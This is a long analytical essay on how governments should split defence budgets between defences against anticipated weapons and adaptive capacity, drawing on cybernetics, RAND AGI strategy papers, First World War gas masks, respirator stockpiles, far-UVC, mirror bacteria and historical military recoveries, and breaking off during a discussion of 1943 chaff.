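A government has to commit most of its defence budget before it knows which weapons a rival will use. It can divide the money between specific defences against the weapons it anticipates and adaptive capacity, meaning the people, spare resources, production and organisation that let it devise and field a response after a surprise. The case for moving money to adaptive capacity is that it should be of some use against weapons nobody anticipated.

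Adaptive capacity is easy to confuse with robustness, redundancy and effect-based defence. Russia jammed GPS-guided shells in Ukraine, and a shell is robust against this if its receiver works through strong interference without anyone modifying it. A second navigation signal adds redundancy, but it helps only if whatever blocks the first signal doesn't also block the second. The American GPS and the European Galileo share a frequency, so one jammer can block both. Adaptive capacity is the team of engineers who work out what the jammer is doing and send new software to the front, together with the factories and officers they depend on. An effect-based defence, such as clean air against anything inhaled, blocks a way of causing harm whatever the weapon, and can do so on the first day.

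The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby drew a similar contrast between a tortoise and a fencer in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The tortoise's shell protects it from blows and bites alike. The fencer wears no armour and parries each thrust, so he has to watch his opponent closely. A defender that relies on adaptive capacity is in a worse position than the fencer, because it usually has to suffer a first attack before it can learn to counter it.

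### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The classic argument for adaptive capacity comes from a dispute about nuclear power. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made it in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* written four days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident began. He distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm, from resilience, which means overcoming difficulties after they occur. He argued that the harms that might happen are endless compared with those that have happened. A society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need to deal with the one it missed. It will have fewer accidents, but an unexpected one is more likely to be a catastrophe.

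Wildavsky thought that relying on resilience alone would overload a society's ability to respond. He favoured guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came.

He developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to Short's summary in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), anticipation is the better strategy only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. If either condition fails, more effort should go to resilience. Britain met both conditions against German bombers in 1940. In 1948, the United States expected a Soviet atomic bomb but had no good defence against one. A defender usually meets neither condition against an unlisted weapon.

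Short, a sociologist, thought Wildavsky had overstated a good case. Public health improved partly because governments watched for hazards and acted early, which is anticipation. He also doubted that trial and error was the best way to learn about new dangers, and would have put more effort into basic science. That criticism applies well to weapons, since a defender who doesn't understand the underlying physics may learn little from being attacked.

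Wildavsky's argument has another weakness when the danger is an enemy. He wanted society to "sample the unknown in small doses" so that it would stay in practice at coping with surprises. But an enemy decides the size of its first attack, and has every reason to make it large. Unlike an equipment failure, an enemy also looks for gaps in the defences. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, and many unlisted weapons could fall under that exception.

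### How many responses a defender needs

Ashby's best-known result sets a minimum on the number of different responses a defender needs. He presented it as a game in which the attacker picks a row of a table, the defender sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Suppose there are nine possible attacks and three possible responses, and that no response leads to the same outcome against two different attacks. Each response can then produce the outcome the defender wants against at most one attack, so three responses can produce it against at most three. Even with the best play, the nine attacks will lead to at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. If the defender can tolerate only one outcome, it needs nine responses.

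Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. With variety measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, it reads

*V*<sub>O</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>D</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>

where *V*<sub>D</sub> is the variety of the attacks (Ashby's "disturbances"), *V*<sub>R</sub> that of the responses and *V*<sub>O</sub> that of the outcomes. People often shorten the law to the claim that a defender needs at least as many responses as there are attacks. That would be bad news for anyone who buys defences one at a time while a rival's AI agents test new ideas for less than a dollar each.

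The short version leaves out the condition that no response works equally well against two attacks. Ashby also showed that if each response gives the same outcome against *k* different attacks, the minimum number of outcomes falls to the number of attacks divided by the product of *k* and the number of responses. With *k* = 3, three responses might be enough for all nine attacks. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements. With those two actions it finds food and avoids many different poisons.

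So a defender with few responses can compensate by making each one broader. It can also develop responses as they are needed. The defender moves second in Ashby's game, and in practice it doesn't need to have every response in advance if it can produce the right one in time. This is the theoretical case for adaptive capacity, and it depends heavily on how fast the defender can produce that response.

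It also depends on the defender seeing what the attacker has done. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. At the speeds Ashby gives, the general's ten signallers can bring him 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, about 6 per cent of what he needs for complete control. He can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. Even if his troops were capable of the right response to every enemy move, he could not tell them which to use. The obvious remedy is to let people lower down decide for themselves. Wildavsky reached a similar conclusion from a different argument, warning that the uniform response of a large organisation is likely to be "as wrong as it is late".

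The law has limits as a guide to spending. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who take it for a general truth may miss other options. Ashby would have partly agreed, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and only describes how a table can be arranged. A defence ministry cannot use the law to work out how many kinds of weapon are possible or how broad any defence will be.

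### The AGI Rideout strategy

In April 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which relies on resilience and on quickly developing countermeasures. Frelinger and Mueller start from the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. The race itself becomes dangerous if governments expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster along the way, whatever course the technology takes, and on keeping its options open afterwards. Their strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it down.

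They draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers acquired a secure second-strike capability. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as these change. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller had listed hardening, concealment and resilience as ways to make an attack on AI facilities look unlikely to succeed.

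Protecting data centres relies mostly on robustness and redundancy. It is valuable because it keeps the defender's research going, but it does not stop a new weapon aimed at something else. Developing countermeasures as an adversary changes is true adaptive capacity, and it is the part of the strategy that matters against a weapon that is not on the defender's list of threats.

According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique, the strategy would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a national intelligence centre for AI, and describes itself as relatively cheap. The critique argues that hardening, dispersal and new agencies would cost a great deal, and that new defence bureaucracies often slow decisions down. It also argues that the strategy contradicts itself by doubting that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI while expecting them to spot dangerous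 uses of AI early. The point about bureaucracy is fair, for the reasons Ashby's general illustrates. The alleged contradiction is less convincing, because a weapon's test or first use is a much more definite event than a model passing some threshold of general ability.

In another RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. It would combine promises between countries not to attack each other's AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a broad programme of national resilience. The programme includes much stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, public training and practice at operating with damaged systems. Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and very unevenly, and thinks many of its advantages will take years to become tangible. He therefore considers the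 danger from weapons that could disarm another country fairly small.

These assumptions make resilience look better than it would against a rival that is decades ahead. Progress in 2026 fits the expectation that advances will be uneven, with mathematics and software far ahead. It fits the expectation that they will be gradual less well, at least in those fields. Several papers by RAND researchers make similar arguments. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) urge leaders to be ready to change their plans because nobody can know AI's course. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience belongs at the core of a competitive AI strategy. Because the papers come from one institution, their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

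### An example with invented numbers

None of this settles how much of a budget should go to adaptive capacity. A small example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose an attack that nobody opposes costs the defender 100. If the defender spends its whole budget on specific defences, it cuts the loss from a listed weapon by 90 and the loss from an unlisted weapon by nothing. If it spends everything on adaptive capacity, it cuts the loss from any weapon by 50. Mixtures work in proportion, so an even split cuts the loss from a listed weapon by 70 and from an unlisted one by 25. When a share *s* of the budget goes to specific defences, the losses are

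listed weapon: 50 − 40*s*

unlisted weapon: 50 + 50*s*

Assume first that the chance of an unlisted attack is fixed at *q*, whatever the defender does. Specific defences alone give an average loss of 10 + 90*q*, and adaptive capacity alone gives 50. The two are equal at *q* = 4/9, so the defender should spend everything on specific defences below that value and everything on adaptive capacity above it. A planner who thinks one attack in ten will be unlisted would therefore buy no adaptive capacity.

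That is a reasonable way to plan for accidents or bad weather, but a rival can look at the defences and choose its weapon accordingly. There is good evidence that attackers do this. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but that terrorists took hostages in other ways instead.

Suppose the rival chooses its weapon and wants to do as much damage as possible. It already owns the listed weapons, but inventing and fielding an unlisted one costs it the equivalent of 30. It will switch to an unlisted weapon when 50 + 50*s* − 30 is greater than 50 − 40*s*, which happens once *s* passes one third. A defender that spends everything on specific defences therefore provokes an unlisted attack and loses 100. If it spends everything on adaptive capacity instead, it faces a listed attack and loses 50. The defender does best by putting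 a third of the budget, or slightly less, into specific defences, because the rival then stays with its listed weapons and the loss is about 37.

The best division changes with the cost of novelty, meaning what the rival must spend to invent and field an unlisted weapon:

| Cost of novelty to the rival | Best share for specific defences | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 100% | 10 |
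| 60 | 67% | 23 |
| 30 | 33% | 37 |
| 12 | 13% | 45 |
| 0 | 0% | 50 |

If AI reduces the cost of a new weapon to zero, the best share of the budget for specific defences also falls to zero, and the loss rises to 50. Until then, specific defences are worth buying even though they do nothing against a new weapon, because they make old weapons less useful. A rival that wants to do more damage then has to pay for a new one. If the defender scrapped these defences because the future is unpredictable, the rival could attack with the weapons it already has.

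AI may not bring the cost near zero, because research is only part of it. Suppose 20 of the 30 goes on research and the other 10 on building the weapon and training people to use it. If AI makes the research ten times cheaper, the total falls to 12, not 3. In that case, the defender should still put about 13 per cent of its budget into specific defences.

Overestimating what novelty costs the rival hurts a defender more than underestimating it. Suppose a defender believes the cost is 30 and puts a third of its budget into specific defences. If the true cost is 40, it loses 37 when it could have lost 32. If the true cost is 20, the rival switches to an unlisted weapon and the defender loses 67 when it could have lost 41. A defender that is unsure how fast its rival's science is moving should therefore lean towards adaptive capacity.

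The rival also has to see how the defender has divided its budget. Otherwise the rival cannot count on the defender's commitment to adaptive capacity, and the defender is tempted to move money towards whichever attack it expects. The only stable outcome is then for the defender to keep a third of its budget in specific defences and the rival to use an unlisted weapon four times in nine. The average loss is 50, and specific defences no longer bring any benefit. The defender therefore has reason to advertise its ability to adapt while keeping quiet about how its specific defences work.

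### Where general capacity may fall short

The assumption that adaptive capacity halves the loss from any weapon is generous. No amount of adaptive capacity would have let Japan defend against the atomic bomb. If it does nothing against the unlisted weapon, and that weapon's novelty still reduces the rival's gain by 30, the rival gains 70 from using it and at most 50 from using an old one. The rival therefore uses the unlisted weapon, and the defender loses 100 however it has divided its budget.

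Intermediate cases give an odd result. Suppose adaptive capacity cuts the loss from an unlisted weapon by 20 and, as before, the loss from a listed one by 50. It now protects less well against surprise, yet the defender should spend its whole budget on it. With no specific defences, the rival is indifferent between its old weapons and a new one. Any spending on specific defences would make the rival choose the new one and raise the loss from 50 to more than 80.

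The example also treats the last pound spent on each kind of defence as being worth as much as the first, which is a good reason not to take its all-or-nothing answers literally. The first vaccine laboratory probably adds more than the tenth, and such diminishing returns favour a mixture even when the rival cannot choose its weapon. If the effect of each defence grew with the square root of spending, half the budget would buy about 71 per cent of the full effect, and an even split at *q* = 4/9 would reduce the average loss from 50 to about 29.

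A harder problem is that general capacity consists of people who know particular things. Germany could build a receiver for 10-centimetre radar within months because it had a strong radio industry, but the same engineers could have done little against a new disease. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about a crisis involving AI-driven attacks. Participants thought that a successful response depended on capabilities built beforehand, and gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan. The analysts would be useful in many computer emergencies but in very few emergencies of other kinds.

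If adaptive capacity carries over only within a scientific field, a rival can look for the defender's weakest field. Putting the whole adaptive budget into one excellent institute would then be a mistake. A few competent people in each of many sciences, with the money and authority to expand quickly, may be worth more. Some of these people will come from programmes against listed threats, so the two parts of the budget overlap. If spending the whole budget on specific defences also cut the loss from unlisted weapons by 10, through the experts it trained, the best share for specific defences would rise from 33 to 37.5 per cent.

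Governments find it difficult to pay for capacity that may sit idle for years. Officials can show a legislature the interceptors they bought, but unused factory space looks like waste. Reserve capacity may also fail when it is needed. In 2012 the American government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions, a vaccine maker, to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. In 2021 the factory contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, which it was also making, and Emergent had to discard about 15 million doses' worth.

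Ordinary methods of ranking risks may make the funding problem worse, because they favour spending on dangers with a known probability. In *Managing Extraordinary Risks*, Helm (2018), of New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, warns that careless use of standard risk management can do more harm than good for some of the gravest dangers to a society.

Surprise drills offer a partial remedy. A government could give its engineers an unfamiliar jammer, time how long they take to defeat it, and check whether a factory can mass-produce the countermeasure. Annual drills would give budget officials a figure to compare with the number of interceptors. But the organisers can test only for surprises they can invent, and a rival far ahead in science could invent others.

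## Defences that block effects rather than particular weapons

An effect-based defence can work against a weapon that nobody anticipated, from the first day it is used. The argument for such defences is that every weapon must do its harm by some route, such as blast, heat, radiation, poison, infection, loss of supplies or corrupted data, and that these routes are few. A measure that blocks one route therefore protects against every weapon that uses it.

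Snyder-Beattie (2025) argues in *The Four Pillars* for defences that block infection rather than target particular pathogens. A government could list viruses and bacteria, rank them by danger and develop a drug or vaccine for each. He thinks this suits natural outbreaks but fails against a determined enemy, because no list is complete and the enemy can modify the agents on it. Soviet laboratories, for instance, engineered a strain of plague to resist more than fifteen antibiotics. But every pathogen has to get into a human body, and Snyder-Beattie considers the lungs the weakest point, since people can sterilise water and cook food but cannot stop breathing. Rich countries have largely ended epidemics of waterborne disease but still have pandemics of respiratory disease.

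Every weapon needs a route, almost by definition, but some of the most worrying inventions are not weapons in this sense. A sensor that finds submarines does no harm itself, but it lets an old torpedo sink them. Because no one can build a submarine that withstands torpedoes, effect-based defence does little against such a sensor.

Weapons can harm people by only a few routes that are known to current science. Nobody in 1890 would have listed radiation, and a rival whose science is decades ahead might find another route. Some known routes also need more than one defence. A filter that stops particles lets gases through, so blocking "anything inhaled" is at least two problems.

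### Gas masks, 1915 to 1918

The best test of the third premise came in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over French lines. The men there had no protection, and the line broke along several miles. Within days Allied soldiers were tying wet cloth pads over their mouths, and by July the British army had issued flannel hoods soaked in a chemical that neutralised chlorine.

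These early masks covered the right route but were specific defences, because the chemical did little against other gases. When Germany turned to phosgene, British chemists had to treat the hoods with a different chemical, which they had ready by the first phosgene attack on British troops in December 1915. That attack injured about a thousand men and killed about 120. The small box respirator of 1916 was a much broader defence. It drew air through charcoal, which traps a wide range of vapours, so it gave some protection against gases its designers had not considered.

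In July 1917 Germany tried two ways around the charcoal gas mask. One was an irritant dust that passed through charcoal and was meant to make soldiers tear off their masks. British designers added a particle filter, and the German shells also spread the dust badly. The other was mustard gas, which burns the skin and eyes and lingers on the ground. It injured about 14,000 British soldiers in three weeks. No army found a good defence, because soldiers could not fight for long in protective oiled suits.

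Yet only about 2 per cent of mustard casualties died, partly because masks kept most of the gas out of their lungs. Over the whole war, gas killed about 8,000 soldiers of the British Empire, under 1 per cent of its military dead. The mask had pushed the attacker onto a less deadly route, but mustard still took those 14,000 men out of the line that summer.

### Respirators for essential workers

A modern respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. At a factor of 100, one particle in a hundred gets through. Snyder-Beattie gives these rough figures:

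| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Half-face elastomeric respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 |
| Powered air-purifying respirator | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | about 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

He favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like facepiece with replaceable filters. It can be stored for more than ten years, and one set of filters can last six months. He estimates that the United States would need to protect between 12 and 45 million workers to keep power, water and hospitals running while everyone else stayed at home. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, which he compares to the price of one B-2 bomber. He also suggests that 30 million could cost less than $500 million. That is under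 $17 each, which is below his price range and depends on savings that manufacturers have not yet achieved at scale.

If an infected person and someone nearby both wear masks that block 99% of particles, the second person inhales a ten-thousandth as many as they would without masks. Snyder-Beattie thinks that if everyone wore them, this might stop person-to-person spread of any respiratory pathogen, since human lungs can only produce so many particles.

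However, the 10,000-fold reduction shrinks sharply if people take their masks off even briefly. Suppose two colleagues wear their masks for a whole eight-hour shift except for five minutes, about 1 per cent of it, when they eat together with nothing filtering the air between them. Averaged over the shift, the reduction falls to about 95-fold. Where people take their masks off therefore seems to matter more than how good the masks are. Snyder-Beattie recognises that the plan needs safe places to eat and sleep, and in an ordinary pandemic he would provide them mainly by keeping people apart.

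Evidence from real outbreaks is encouraging but limited. Yanaka, Taniguchi and colleagues found in *Minimising the duration of N95 respirator use during hospital SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks* that targeted use of N95 masks by everyone on affected wards was associated with control of the outbreaks. This doesn't establish that the masks controlled them, and N95s protect less than the masks Snyder-Beattie wants to stockpile.

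### Cleaning indoor air

Filters and ultraviolet lamps could provide some of the safe places. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 200 to 235 nanometres. It damages microbes in the air but appears safe for skin and eyes within exposure limits, so the lamps can run while people are in the room. Physics World's *Far-UVC light zaps airborne pathogens in realistic conditions* describes a room-sized test in which researchers released bacteria continuously. The lamps reduced the amount in the air by 92 per cent, equivalent to replacing the room's air an extra 35 times an hour. These figures are consistent if ordinary ventilation was already replacing the air about three times an hour, since the share of bacteria remaining would be 3/(3 + 35), or 8 per cent.

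Trials that count sick people have shown much weaker results. British researchers gave portable air filters to 48 care homes, compared them with 47 others and found no evidence of fewer winter respiratory infections, according to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* Joseph Allen of Harvard, who was not involved, objected that nobody could tell how often the filters were on. The University of Bristol, which ran the trial, reported high compliance. Conventional germicidal lamps did slightly better in four Australian homes, reducing respiratory infections by about 12 per cent, according to The Medical Republic's *UV light tech cuts respiratory infections in aged care*.

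Far-UVC has had one small trial in care homes, in Denmark. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, found 88 per cent fewer hospital-treated infections in a home with lamps in its common rooms than in ten homes without lamps. A second home also had lamps in the residents' own rooms, but its reduction was only 31 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding lamps should not reduce the benefit, and the trial had only one home for each lamp arrangement and no randomisation, so the difference probably has more to do with the homes than with the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the paper lists the lamps' manufacturer among its affiliations.

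Cleaner air prevents less illness than one would expect, plausibly because a ceiling lamp treats the air of the room, but a carer leaning over a resident breathes on them from half a metre away. In a catastrophe people would keep their distance and leave the machines on, so the care-home trials may understate what clean air could do. For now, the evidence for cleaning air comes mainly from measurements of the air. The nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity is paying two teams about $1 million to test far-UVC on viruses that infected people breathe out, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025).

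### Sequencing and broad medicines

Masks only help if people know when to wear them, so someone has to notice the attack. Most medical tests check for one specific pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab, and analysts search the results for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. This matters most for an infection that spreads without obvious symptoms. HIV takes eight to ten years to cause severe symptoms and circulated for decades before doctors discovered it.

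Snyder-Beattie aims to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it, which he thinks a programme costing less than $100 million a year could do. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so the programme would have to detect the pathogen by the time roughly 0.1 per cent of people, some eight million, had been infected. That is a very late warning if the disease is usually fatal, but 99.9 per cent of people would still be uninfected.

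Medicines have moved in the same direction, though less far. For about fifty years the US defence department developed them against a defined list of agents. Its Chemical and Biological Defense Program's *Approach for Research, Development, and Acquisition of Medical Countermeasure and Test Products* (2022) replaced the list with the goal of reducing agents' effects, noting that Covid had been on no threat list. Soldiers would first get broad products, such as drugs that strengthen the immune system, and tests that look for the body's reaction instead of the agent. These would keep them functioning while laboratories identified the agent and developed a specific product. That product may be slow to arrive, since Campbell de Baustista and Smith (2026), in *Accelerating Medical Countermeasure Capabilities via Capability Portfolio Management (CPM) and Adaptive Acquisitions*, put the usual development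 time at more than five years, by which point the threat may have changed.

In practice "broad" often means one family of viruses. *Medical Countermeasures Platform Technologies Accelerates the Development of Medical CBRN Defense Solutions* (Burkhalter, 2025) describes an army programme to replace "one bug, one drug" with antibodies that developers can adapt within a family. The programme still chooses its families from agents of interest, so it relies on a list, though a shorter and coarser one. Even drugs that work across a single family are mostly still a goal. In August 2026 BARDA (2026), the US agency that funds emergency medicines, raised a prize for such antivirals to $150 million. The first nine winners are working on the two families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya, and neither family has an approved broad-spectrum drug.

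Treating the injury comes closer to a true effect-based defence. BARDA's *TACTIC Pre Solicitation Notice* reasons that possible chemical agents are too varied to develop an antidote for each, and asks for drugs that treat the damage many of them cause. Doctors could use such a drug without knowing the agent, but it can only help after the harm has begun.

### Blast, supplies and data

Outside medicine, effect-based defences tend to be old and unglamorous. Dispersal limits the damage from any one explosion, however it was delivered. Ukraine moved many of its military aircraft off their main bases in the hours before Russia's first missiles arrived in February 2022, and most survived. Oil stockpiles are equally useful whether mines or a cyberattack stopped the tankers, and members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to ninety days of net imports.

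Manual controls do the same for corrupted data. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this without knowing how the hackers had got in, but it depended on having switches that a person could operate and staff who remembered how, which many newer grids lack.

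One form of encryption also works against every method of codebreaking. A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the two parties use once and destroy. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that nobody can decipher the message without the key, so no advance in mathematics will help a rival, however many AI agents it has. But someone has to deliver the whole key in advance, so a government could protect a few vital orders this way, but not the internet.

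Governments tend to let these measures lapse, as they do with other idle capacity. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States distributed about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile. It did not replace most of them, and had about 12 million when the Covid pandemic began.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the clearest example of a hazard that a list of particular weapons would probably have missed. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against trying, as the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts.

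Immune systems recognise invaders largely by shape. *Microbial Primer* explains that people, animals and plants might therefore all fail to clear a mirror bacterium, which could then grow inside them even if it produced no toxins. Existing drugs could fail for the same reason. Simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* indicate that antibiotics would bind less well to a mirror bacterium. The body might still have some defence. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some natural bacteria have coats made of mirror-image amino acids, and that an experimental vaccine based on one such coat produced antibodies, though the vaccine would probably not produce the stronger immune response that depends on T cells.

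Physical barriers should work regardless of handedness. A filter catches particles by their size and motion, and a mirror bacterium would have the same size and weight as its natural counterpart. Ordinary ultraviolet light and simple disinfectants such as bleach have no handedness, so they should damage both equally. This is good evidence for the third premise, since the engineers who designed these filters did not know about mirror life.

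Even a "pathogen-agnostic" sequencing system could miss a mirror-life pathogen altogether, because standard machines copy or read DNA with natural enzymes, which do not work on mirror-image DNA. Detecting it would require chemical or optical methods. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes an optical method that uses the handedness of the light that molecules emit.

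Barriers might still not be enough if the bacteria lived in soil and dust. The source could not be masked, so a worker outdoors would have a protection factor of 100 instead of 10,000, which Snyder-Beattie doubts would be enough. People would also need filtered buildings for as long as the contamination lasted. He wants to know whether ordinary households could filter their homes within two weeks using furnace fans and insulation, which nobody has properly tested.

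Crops and livestock are harder to protect than people because they cannot wear masks. In a later essay, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 95 per cent of biological risk to attacks on humans. That may be fair for deliberate attacks in general, but a mirror bacterium could infect people and their crops and livestock at the same time. *Microbial Primer* concludes that neither containment nor countermeasures can make the risk acceptable. The RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts prevention first and treats countermeasures as "constrained contingencies".

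### Familiar effects in overwhelming numbers

A rival may not need a new effect if it can produce enough of an old one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that lethal drones could be the size of insects, and that one for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. They are right about the space, since a hangar 100 metres long, 80 wide and 20 high would allow each of eight billion drones about 20 cubic centimetres, or four teaspoons.

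Machines this small carry only enough battery for a short flight, so something larger has to bring them close to their targets. That gives the defender a chance to intercept, but not one to rely on. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them near several Russian air bases, and damaged or destroyed a number of bombers.

The drones would kill by explosive or poison, and a closed window might stop many of them. But suppose a city of a million people has protection that stops all but one drone in a thousand. If the attacker sends one drone per person, about 1,000 people die. If the attacker sends a hundred per person, about 95,000 die with the same protection. The outcome depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse judge that swarms are currently much cheaper to build than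 to protect against.

A larger arsenal can also overcome nuclear shelters. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly all its residents, and Finland has 4.8 million for its 5.6 million people. If a shelter halves the distance at which a blast kills, it cuts the lethal area around each explosion to a quarter, but a rival with four times as many warheads can cover the original area again. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that automated industry could one day multiply arsenals by orders of magnitude. To offset a thousandfold increase, shelters would have to reduce the killing distance by a factor of about 32, and the people inside would still run out of food.

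### Designing around a visible defence

A government cannot hide forty million respirators, so a rival can buy one, take it apart and look for something it doesn't stop. AI makes that search easier.

A barrier that a rival can work around still helps, but only when the remaining routes are harder to use. The rival then has fewer and worse options, and in the budget example a useful new weapon becomes more expensive. In the gas war, Germany took more than two years after Ypres to find a good way past the mask, and what it found killed a much smaller share of its victims. Protecting the lungs pushes an attacker towards skin, food and water, which people can defend more easily. But closing one gap in a computer network may just send the attacker to the next, with little extra effort.

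A rival can alter a virus to get past a vaccine, but doing so does not change how a fibre filter catches small particles. A good physical barrier is therefore one of the few defences that a government can safely advertise.

A rival would probably find it easier to exploit delays in distribution. Respirators in a national warehouse are no use in the first days, and a rival could spread a silent infection before anyone handed them out. Snyder-Beattie wants most of the world's critical workers to have one within 24 hours of an alarm. To meet that target, power stations and hospitals would already need to have respirators in the right sizes and staff who had practised putting them on.

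## Recovering after the first use

Respirators and filters have to be in place before an attack. Adaptive capacity starts to matter afterwards, and some of its advocates argue that a defender who recovers quickly enough hardly needs to predict the weapon. They focus on recovery time, the time between a weapon's first use and the wide deployment of a countermeasure.

Fast recovery can stand in for prediction only under five conditions:

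- The defender survives the first use.
- It can observe the weapon and understand how it works.
- A countermeasure is physically possible.
- The defender can field the countermeasure before its losses become decisive.
- The attacker does not bring out its next novelty sooner.

A defender needs to meet all five conditions. Japan could not have met the third against the atomic bomb. But armies have met all five fairly often, and the argument for adaptation rests mainly on their experience.

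### Finkel's seven cases

The fullest historical case for adaptation is *On Flexibility* (2011) by Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer. Most armies plan their forces around intelligence about the enemy and forecasts of the next battlefield. Finkel argues that these efforts have generally failed to prevent surprise, and that relying on them too heavily makes an army easier to surprise. He would shift some of the effort to recovering from surprise.

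He looks for four kinds of flexibility. An army has flexible doctrine if its officers may question the official view and prepare for more than one kind of war. It has organisational and technological flexibility if its units and weapons are varied enough that something still works when the main weapon doesn't. Its commanders are flexible if they let juniors act on their own when conditions change. The fourth kind is a quick way to pass lessons from the unit that learned them to all the others.

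Finkel grades an army's recovery on four levels, according to Marcus's (2014) review of *On Flexibility*. At the best level, the army recovers completely and finds a response that puts the enemy under pressure in turn. At the second, it cancels the damage but finds no such response, and at the third, it only reduces the damage. An army that cannot reduce the damage has failed.

Finkel counts four successful recoveries. Germany recovered from British chaff and from the Soviet T-34 tank, and in 1973 Israel recovered from Egyptian anti-tank missiles and Arab anti-aircraft missiles. The three failures he counts are Britain against German armour and anti-tank tactics, the Soviet Union against guerrillas in Afghanistan, and France in 1940. He describes the British and Soviet recoveries as slow and only the French case as an outright failure.

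*On Flexibility / Meir Finkel* (Asher, 2015), a review, objects that knowing the enemy's intentions prevents surprise far more often than it leads to disaster. Asher is a retired Israeli intelligence officer, but Finkel's own cases partly support him, because several of the victims had the information they needed and did not use it. Seven cases chosen to illustrate a theory are also not enough to estimate how often flexible armies fail, and it is easy to find flexibility in an army already known to have recovered. The cases are better evidence of what recovery involved and how long it took.

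### Germany and British chaff, 1943

Britain and Germany both understood chaff before either used it, and each held back for fear that the other would copy it. O'Dell recounts in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that German trials in 1942 horrified Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe. He forbade further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret leaked.

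German night defence relied on radar that followed one bomber at a time while a controller on the ground steered a fighter towards it. On the night of 24 July 1943, a British force of 746 bombers on its way to Hamburg dropped 92 million metal strips, which produced as many radar echoes as about 11,000 aircraft. The British lost 1.5 per cent of the bombers, compared with 7.2 per cent in a raid on the same city in similar weather a year earlier.

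Most of this advantage disappeared within a month. Losses on the next three Hamburg raids, all within ten days, were 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent, though a violent thunderstorm caused some of the losses on the last raid. On 17 August the British lost 7 per cent of the force that attacked the rocket station at Peenemünde, in moonlight that helped the German fighters. But the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* gives losses of 7.6 and 6.3 per cent for two raids on Berlin, the second ending on 4 September, after which the British left the city alone until November. The RAF's own studies had concluded that three months of losses at 7 per cent would make a bomber force useless.

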